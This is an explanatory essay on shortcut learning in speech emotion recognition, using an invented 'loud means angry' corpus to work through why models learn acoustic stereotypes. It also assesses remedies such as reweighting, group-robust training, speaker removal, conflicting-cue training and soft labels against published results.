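A model can learn an acoustic stereotype even if every label is correct and every recording is clean. Training favours whatever rule predicts most of the labels, and the typical sound of an emotion is a good predictor. Researchers working on images and text have met the same problem, and some of their remedies have now been tried in speech emotion recognition. The gains are often small outside the tests the remedies were designed for.

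### Shortcuts in other fields

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account. A network could learn many rules that fit its training data. Many of these, including shortcuts, also work on new data of the same kind, but only a few keep working when the data change systematically. Most benchmarks draw their test data from the same source as the training data, so they cannot distinguish a shortcut from the rule the designers intended.

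One of their examples is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but standard image networks label it an elephant because they rely on texture and largely ignore shape. Loudness in anger is closer to this example than to the better-known one of networks that recognise cows by the grass around them. Skin texture is a real property of an elephant, unlike the grass around a cow, and the network goes wrong only because it uses texture in place of all the other properties.

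### Why the simple cue wins

Networks tend to learn simple cues first. According to Geirhos and colleagues, what counts as simple depends on the network's design, the training data, the loss and the optimiser. The usual optimiser favours simple functions, and the usual loss tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Loudness is one of the simplest acoustic cues, since it is little more than the average energy of the wave.

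A model learns less from a clip as it becomes more confident of the correct label, because the loss adjusts the model's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. At the start, p is 0.5 for an angry clip. Once the model has learned that loud clips are usually angry, p rises to 0.9 for a loud angry clip, and 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The model then learns a fifth as much from that clip about pitch, rhythm or voice quality.

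Typical examples also have most of the weight in the average loss. In the invented corpus, 1,800 of the 2,000 clips fit the rule "loud means angry". The 200 exceptions are 100 quiet angry clips and 100 loud clips of other emotions. Before training, every clip has the same loss, so the quiet angry clips contribute 5% of the total. A model that gives anger a probability of 0.9 for loud clips and 0.1 for quiet ones cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. The exceptions then account for 71% of the remaining loss. But a rule that improves predictions for the exceptions and makes those for typical clips slightly worse can still raise the average loss, because there are nine times as many typical clips.

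Finally, many rules can fit the training data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, location or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to tell them apart. The network learned location, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Similarly, if every angry clip in a corpus is loud, fast and high-pitched, a rule based on any of these cues will fit. Only clips in which the cues don't all occur together can show which rule is better.

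### When the quiet angry clips begin to matter

A weighted loss makes some clips count for more. If ℓ is the loss on a clip and w its weight, training minimises

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the model can also measure vocal tension, which points to the right answer for 80% of clips, whether they are loud or quiet. Among quiet clips, the odds of anger are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A tense voice multiplies those odds by 80/20, or four, which makes them 4 to 9. That is a 31% probability of anger, so the best answer is still "not angry". Even a model that combines both cues perfectly will therefore miss every quiet angry clip, and its accuracy will be 90%, the same as with loudness alone.

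Now give each of the 200 exceptions a weight of w and leave the others at 1. The odds for the same clip become

$$\text{odds of anger} = \frac{100\,w}{900}\times 4 = \frac{4w}{9}$$

They reach even at w = 2.25:

| Weight on each exception | Quiet angry clips found | Accuracy on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 2 | 0% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 80% | 80% |

Below 2.25, the weight changes the model's probabilities but none of its answers. Above 2.25, the model follows vocal tension whenever the two cues disagree. A real model has many graded cues, so it would change less abruptly. A practical problem, shown in the last column, is that a researcher who chooses the weight by accuracy on an ordinary test set will choose 1.

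Group-robust training sets the weights automatically. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which applies the idea to speech recognition, writes this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \text{average loss of group } g$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the groups' weights close to equal. If all four groups in the loudness example count equally, each exception has a weight of 9. Cutting every group down to 100 clips has the same effect but discards 1,600 of the 2,000.

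*EMO-Debias* (2025) applies reweighting, downsampling and group-robust training to speech emotion recognition, with groups defined by gender. A model could perform equally well on men and women and still miss quiet anger, since the angry clips from both could be mostly loud. To use these methods against a stereotype, researchers must first label the atypical clips, perhaps using listeners' arousal ratings.

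*EMO-Debias* also describes a weakness of group-robust training. A network can reach almost zero loss on the worst group's training clips and still fail on new clips from that group, presumably because it has memorised the training clips. One correction adds a term proportional to 1/√n for a group of n clips, so the term is three times as large for 100 clips as for 900.

Weighting also magnifies labelling errors. If raters wrongly labelled 5% of the 900 quiet clips of other emotions as angry, 45 of the 145 quiet clips labelled "angry" would be mislabelled, and each would receive the same extra weight as a correctly labelled one. Weighting cannot help if a corpus contains no quiet anger.

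### Background sounds as shortcuts

Some shortcuts might be easier to remove after training, by changing how a classifier compares vectors. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (May 2026) tested this for background noise. They mixed everyday sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, and kept 16,378 mixtures. They tested few-shot classification, in which a model receives only a few labelled examples of each sound before it classifies new clips. The new clips had the same backgrounds as the examples of that sound in the matched tests, while in the mismatched tests the backgrounds no longer indicated the sound.

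Accuracy was lower in nearly all the mismatched tests, and the gap often grew with more examples. For a standard classifier on a small four-layer network, the gap grew from 6.7 points with one example of each sound to 12.7 points with five, probably because extra examples with the same backgrounds strengthened the shortcut.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues then looked at the network's vectors, which have a magnitude (length) and a direction. Adding a background shortened the vectors by about a quarter but hardly turned them. Their average cosine similarity to the direction of the clean sound, where 1 means the same direction, fell only from 0.927 to 0.914. A classifier that compares directions alone should therefore be less affected by the background. The table shows how many points of accuracy each classifier lost in the mismatched tests, with five examples of each sound:

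| Encoder | Standard classifier | Compares directions | Proto-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small four-layer network | 12.7 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| ResNet12, a deeper network | 10.8 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| CLAP, a large pretrained encoder | 8.5 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.1 |

The direction-based classifier halved the drop in accuracy on the small network but did not reduce it on the other three. Even on the small network, the standard classifier was more accurate in the mismatched tests, at 63.1% against 59.2%. The direction-based classifier's accuracy fell less mainly because it started lower.

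Proto-LP did much better on CLAP and three other large encoders, and this seems more likely to be because it uses the similarities among the unlabelled test clips than because it ignores magnitude. Abu Ayoub and colleagues give the second explanation, but the direction-based classifier ignores magnitude too.

For emotion recognition, these results suggest that room noise or microphone hiss could become a shortcut even with a large encoder. They give no reason to expect that comparing vectors by direction will remove an acoustic stereotype. The loudness of an angry voice is part of the target sound, and nothing in the experiment indicates that typical and unusual anger differ mainly in vector magnitude.

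A vector's magnitude may also carry evidence of emotion. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* introduces DAS, a system that keeps only the vectors with the largest magnitudes, on the assumption that emotional moments produce stronger activity. On clips whose words and tone conflict, this selection gave 59.4% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for a random selection, but on dialogue from *Friends* the random selection did slightly better.

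### More varied data

The most direct remedy is to collect recordings in which emotions occur without their usual acoustic cues. Enlarging the corpus may not be enough, because a larger corpus can repeat the same correlation between cues and emotions.

*Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* measured the effect of variety on languages that were absent from the emotion training data. The figures are averages over nine combinations of training and test language:

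| Training | Average recall on the new language |
|---|---|
| One other language | 59.5% |
| Four other languages | 73.2% |
| Four, with speaker removal | 76.9% |
| Four, with clips of the same emotion pulled together | 80.1% |
| Four, with both methods | 82.3% |
| The test language itself | 91.9% |

Adding three languages raised recall by 13.7 points, so the benefit of the extra data carried over to new speakers and a new language. But much of the gain may have come from adding recordings similar to the test set, which was all acted. The gain averaged 25 points when the single training language was English, taken from *Friends*, and about five points when it was Mandarin, from a large acted corpus.

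The German test set also had only 38 clips, and the French one had 42. Only 300 of the training clips were unscripted, all from Urdu talk shows, so the experiment provides little evidence about spontaneous speech. A direct comparison would mean training one model on acted speech and another on the same amount of spontaneous speech, then testing both on quiet anger that listeners recognise.

### Training on conflicting words and tone

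A model that relies on the words can be trained on clips where the words mislead. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACR-Net*. Their system turns the audio into one vector and the transcript into another. With S for the cosine similarity between the two, an extra term in the loss is

$$\begin{cases}1-S & \text{if words and tone agree}\\ \max(0,\,S-m) & \text{if they conflict}\end{cases}$$

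When words and tone conflict, the term penalises similarity above a margin m, which makes it harder for the words to override the evidence in the voice. The best version used m = 0.5.

With the extra term, the system correctly identified the emotion in the voice for 76.5% of the clips in the researchers' own synthetic benchmark, compared with 53.0% without it. But the remedy was built for this test. The training and test clips came from the same speech synthesiser, and the researchers kept only clips in which emotion2vec+ recognised the intended emotion with at least 50% confidence, which would remove many unusual expressions.

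Conflicting pairs can also introduce a new shortcut. In the conflicting clips, sad words never occur with a sad voice, so a model could learn to rule out the emotion in the words. With four equally common vocal emotions, this would raise its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which a dataset of questions about images was rearranged to remove shortcuts but turned out to have its own. Pairing every sentence with every tone equally often avoids the problem.

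Zhang, Shao and colleagues report accuracies of 76% to 93% on five ordinary corpora, but do not give the system's accuracy on them without the extra term. Chen, Ho and colleagues trained models on conflicting clips, but most of the improvement did not carry over to existing recordings.

DAS, which has separate pathways for words and sound, improved on conflicting clips without training on any. It scored 59.4% on the TWIN-SER benchmark, compared with 47.3% for a Whisper classifier. About half of this gain came from simply joining the two pathways' vectors. The researchers chose some of DAS's settings because they worked best on TWIN-SER, but all the alternatives in that comparison still beat the Whisper classifier by at least eight points.

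DAS may well rely less on the words, but its gain did not carry over to ordinary speech from unfamiliar corpora, where words and tone did not conflict. It scored 51.1% on Emo-Emilia and 68.1% on EMO-DB, against 50.5% and 68.8% for Whisper.

### Removing the speaker or the corpus

Adversarial training is meant to remove information that might serve as a shortcut, such as the speaker's identity. A second classifier learns to identify the speaker from the encoder's vectors, while the encoder learns both to recognise emotion and to make that classifier fail.

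In *SISER*, Choi, Kang and Kim (2026) push the speaker classifier towards giving every speaker the same probability (1/8 each for their eight training speakers). Gradient reversal, the simpler method, only pushes the classifier to be wrong, which the encoder could achieve by making one speaker sound like another. On new speakers in IEMOCAP, average recall was 56.5% without speaker removal, 57.0% with gradient reversal and 60.6% with their method.

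The four-point gain is doubtful, however. The paper gives 62.7% as the average over the ten splits of the data, but the results it lists for each split average 59.6%. The same table gives 59.2% for the system without speaker removal, which did better on six of the ten splits.

Speaker removal gave more encouraging results across languages. It added 3.7 points to the model trained on four languages, and 2.2 points when the model already used the other method. Adding it to the other method helped in all nine combinations, including the three with 1,400 Mandarin test clips. The benefit was small, but it persisted when the language changed, which speaker removal does not directly address.

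Such training works best when speaker and emotion are unrelated in the data. *SelfTTS* (2026), a speech synthesis paper, points out that gradient reversal can fail when only one speaker is expressive. If all the angry speech in a corpus came from one caller, anger would be hard to separate from that caller's identity. The same method can target the type of recording instead of the speaker. Ge and colleagues used it to train a model to ignore whether speech was synthetic, but the model generalised no better.

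Developers can also add variety to the training data instead of erasing information. *CO-VADA* (2025) converts emotional recordings into the voices of other speakers, chosen to counter a biased classifier's associations, and adds them to the training set. However, Lin and colleagues warn that voice conversion also changes prosody and speaking rate, which are evidence of emotion.

### Graded labels

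Unusual expressions often divide listeners, and a majority vote hides the disagreement. Suppose two of five listeners hear anger in a level voice and three hear neutral speech. The majority label is "neutral", so training penalises the model for any probability it gives to anger. A soft label preserves this split, with targets of 0.4 for anger and 0.6 for neutral.

With only five listeners, a share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.22, so some researchers smooth the votes. With C emotions, n votes for one of them and N votes in total, *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* uses

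$$\text{target} = \frac{\alpha+n}{\alpha C+N}$$

With α = 0.75 and four emotions, the target becomes 0.34 for anger, 0.47 for neutral and 0.09 for each of the others. Both versions keep evidence of quiet anger that the majority label would discard. But if all the listeners miss the anger, the soft label will be wrong too.

*Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) extends the idea to a nine-by-nine grid of valence and arousal. The centre of the predicted distribution follows the ratings on both scales, and on average the emotions fall into the circular arrangement that psychologists describe. This is evidence that a model can learn graded targets, but it could reproduce the average positions of anger and calm and still misplace quiet anger. Testing the model on clips that listeners disagree about, against votes from new listeners, would show whether the extra detail helps with unusual expressions.

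Soft labels also change how models are scored. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) notes that scoring against a single label can make a model look wrong even when it chose an emotion that just as many listeners heard. A model trained on soft labels may therefore score better against soft labels without recognising any more quiet anger, so a fair comparison should test it and a model trained on single labels against both kinds of label.

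### What it costs to remove a cue

Removing a cue also removes whatever real evidence it carried. Ma and colleagues, for example, list higher intensity among the cues that make speech sound confident, so a model that ignored loudness completely would lose that evidence. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing speaker identity more strongly may also discard information about emotion.

How much accuracy a model loses without a typical cue depends on where it will be used. In the loudness example, a model that used only vocal tension would be right 80% of the time, and one that used only loudness would be right whenever a clip fitted the usual pattern. Removing loudness therefore raises accuracy only if fewer than 80% of the clips in use fit the pattern. It may still be worthwhile above that level if missing quiet anger is especially harmful.

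*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) found that fake-speech detectors relied heavily on the non-speech parts of recordings. Trimming those parts during training removed the shortcut but considerably lowered overall performance. Combining several datasets without trimming did not remove the shortcut.

For emotion, a milder option is to set each training clip to a random volume. This teaches the model to ignore the speaker's distance from the microphone, but preserves the pitch, voice quality and changes in loudness within the clip that distinguish a shout from a recording played loudly. The model still needs examples of quiet anger to learn to recognise it.
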